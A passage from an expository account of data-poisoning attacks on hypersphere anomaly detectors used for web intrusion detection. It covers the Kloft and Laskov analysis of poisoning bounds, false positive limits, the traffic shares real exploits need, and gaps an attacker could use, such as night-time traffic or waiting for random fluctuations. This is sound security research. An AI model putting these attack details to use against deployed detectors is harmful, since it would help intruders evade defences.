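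The mail filter shows how much this can matter. Suppose it has a large window and honest mail keeps arriving in equal numbers at (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3). An attacker with 27 percent of the mail can move the centre 0.37 radii, at which point the filter starts rejecting the messages at (1, 1) and (1, 3). The messages at (3, 1) and (3, 3) hold the centre back less firmly. With 31 percent, he can drag the disc past those too and reach the target. Under the ceiling formula, he would have needed two thirds of the mail.

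Kloft and Laskov counter the attack by monitoring the false positive rate, the fraction of honest points that the detector rejects. If the rate exceeds a limit α, the detector stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state. In the mail filter, this would end the attack at about 0.37 radii, when the filter starts rejecting half the honest mail.

The limit also gives a new ceiling. While the false positive rate is at most α, at least a fraction 1 − α of honest points still pull the centre back. The rejected points may all have come from the rear of the original sphere, up to one radius behind its centre, so their absence can add at most α radii to the average contribution of an honest point. The expected change per incoming point is then at most

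[ν + α(1 − ν) − (1 − ν)(1 − α)D] / n,

and setting this to zero gives

E(D) ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

For ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, the ceiling is about 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 before. A looser limit of α = 0.05 raises it to 0.108.

A very strict limit would keep learning switched off almost permanently. To find a workable value, Kloft and Laskov mixed normal web requests with an attack in various proportions and recorded the highest false positive rate in each case. They chose a limit of 0.5 percent. Their measurement was coarse because they used only 500 held-out requests, and 0.5 percent of 500 is two and a half requests.

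### How much traffic real exploits require

Kloft and Laskov then calculated the share of the data an attacker would need to supply for the exploits in their earlier web-traffic test, this time using all 69 attack instances in the 20 classes. They trained the detector on 1,000 random requests, kept the false positive rate at 0.1 percent, and took the median distance of each class from the boundary. They repeated this ten times.

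The 20 exploit classes lay at distances D of between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere. Solving the simple ceiling for ν shows that the attacker must supply a share D/(1 + D) of the data, which is 5.5 percent for the nearest exploit and 15.2 percent for the furthest. Fifteen of the classes required at least 13 percent. Allowing for a false positive limit of 0.5 percent lowers the range to between 5.0 and 14.8 percent.

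Simulated attacks agreed with these predictions. For the furthest exploit, which targets Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded at 16 percent. For the nearest, an overflow in ALT-N WebAdmin, it failed at 4.5 percent and succeeded at 6 percent.

Kloft and Laskov argue that such shares of the traffic could be prohibitively hard to supply on highly visible sites, but they would be easy to supply on the server they recorded. It received about 14,500 requests a day, or ten a minute, so the furthest exploit requires about 2,600 attack requests a day, fewer than two a minute. With a window of 1,000 and 16 percent of the traffic, the attack would take less than five hours on average.

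### The remaining assumptions

The ceiling assumes that honest traffic stays centred on the same point. If the mean of that traffic drifts towards the target, the ceiling rises by the same distance. A drift of 0.03 radii would cut the share of the data an attacker needs for the nearest exploit from 5.5 to 2.7 percent. Kloft and Laskov had objected to infinite memory because traffic changes, yet their simulations drew honest requests at random from a fixed pool, which removes any change over time.

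Drift can also trigger the false positive limit. When honest users change their habits, the detector rejects more of their requests, just as it does under attack. It may then stop learning and return to an outdated state when it should be adapting to the new habits.

The repaired bound also requires honest data to be symmetric about the original centre along the attack direction. Otherwise the centre might tend to lie behind its starting point, and a reset would help the attacker by moving it forward. Gaussian data satisfy this condition, but some kernels can break it, including the widely used radial basis function kernel. Kloft and Laskov say the bounds remain accurate in practice, but they ran their attack experiments with a linear kernel, so the results are not evidence about the radial basis function kernel.

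To use the ceiling, an operator must also know ν, the attacker's share of the data. He cannot measure it from the traffic, because the attack points look normal. The share may vary during the day. If honest traffic falls to a quarter at night, an attacker who sends at a constant rate sees his share rise from 5.5 to about 19 percent. With a short window, the level of protection then depends on the attacker's share in the quietest hours rather than on his daily average.

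To estimate the false positive rate, Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming data, for instance for 24 hours, before training on it. On their server, a rate of 0.5 percent would mean about 73 rejections a day, enough for a reasonable estimate. But someone still has to decide which rejected requests were harmless. If the operator counts all rejections, an attacker can stop the detector from learning by sending obviously abnormal requests. Kloft and Laskov do not study attacks that cause false alarms.

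Even if all these conditions hold, the ceiling limits only the average displacement, so individual runs can exceed it. For ν = 0.05 and a window of n = 1,000 points, Nelson and Joseph's variance bound allows a long-run standard deviation of 0.024 radii, almost half the ceiling. The actual standard deviation depends on how widely honest points spread along the attack direction, and could be as low as 0.005 radii. The nearest exploit is about 0.005 radii beyond the ceiling, so an attacker who can track the centre might wait for a large enough random fluctuation and send the exploit then. A larger window reduces this risk because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

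The proof covers only detectors that remove the mean. The ceiling also holds if the detector removes the oldest point and accepts all honest ones, because a window of the latest traffic balances at the same distance. It may not hold if the detector removes the nearest point, because a new honest point can then replace another honest point and leave the attack points in place. Kloft and Laskov justify analyzing removal of the mean by noting that it differs from removal of the nearest point only by a constant factor, but they showed this for an attacker who supplies all the data.

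### Exponential growth at short distances

As in the earlier test with 250 training points, exponential growth has little effect at these distances. An attacker who supplies all new data against 1,000 clean points needs about 196 points to reach the furthest exploit if the detector has infinite memory, and about 179 if it has a finite window and removes the mean.

Kloft and Laskov's representation of requests helps explain why the exploits lay so close. They scaled every vector of byte-sequence counts to the same length so that long requests would not look anomalous just because they were long. Since counts cannot be negative, even an exploit that shares no three-byte sequence with normal traffic can lie only a limited distance from the centre. The exponential bound could matter more with a representation in which unusual items can lie many radii away.

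Infinite memory helps considerably at short distances if honest traffic is stable and the attacker's share is barely sufficient. With 16 percent of the traffic, reaching the furthest exploit takes an average of 3,343 incoming points when the detector uses a window of 1,000 points. With infinite memory and 1,000 clean points at the start, the same calculation gives about 27,300, roughly eight times as many. The attacker still reaches the exploit, but his progress is already slow near the limit of what his share allows, and the accumulated data slow it further.

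### Later use of the analysis

Joseph and colleagues used the hypersphere as a teaching example in their 2019 textbook. It opens the part on attacks that corrupt training data, ahead of two chapters of practical studies. They present it as a simple game between attacker and learner that can be analyzed theoretically.

Some recent research on poisoned anomaly detectors does not build on this work. *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection* (Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, 2025) proves results about detectors trained on falsified readings from smart electricity meters, but cites neither Nelson and Joseph nor Kloft and Laskov. Unlike theirs, its attacker cannot add points and has to falsify existing ones, because utilities register every meter and collect readings at set times.

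The learning theory paper *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who sees the training data and one test example, then alters up to a fraction η of the training data to make the learner fail on that example. It cites the Berkeley group's 2006 paper (Barreno and colleagues) for this kind of attack.

When no available rule has to fit the data perfectly, the smallest excess error a learner can guarantee over the best rule is provably √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Here η is the fraction of the data the adversary can corrupt, and d, the VC dimension, measures how rich the set of possible rules is. For d = 1 and η = 0.01, the excess error is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Collecting more data does not remove this error if the adversary can still corrupt the same fraction. The learner also has to make random choices, because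 an adversary can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 1 with a small amount of poison.
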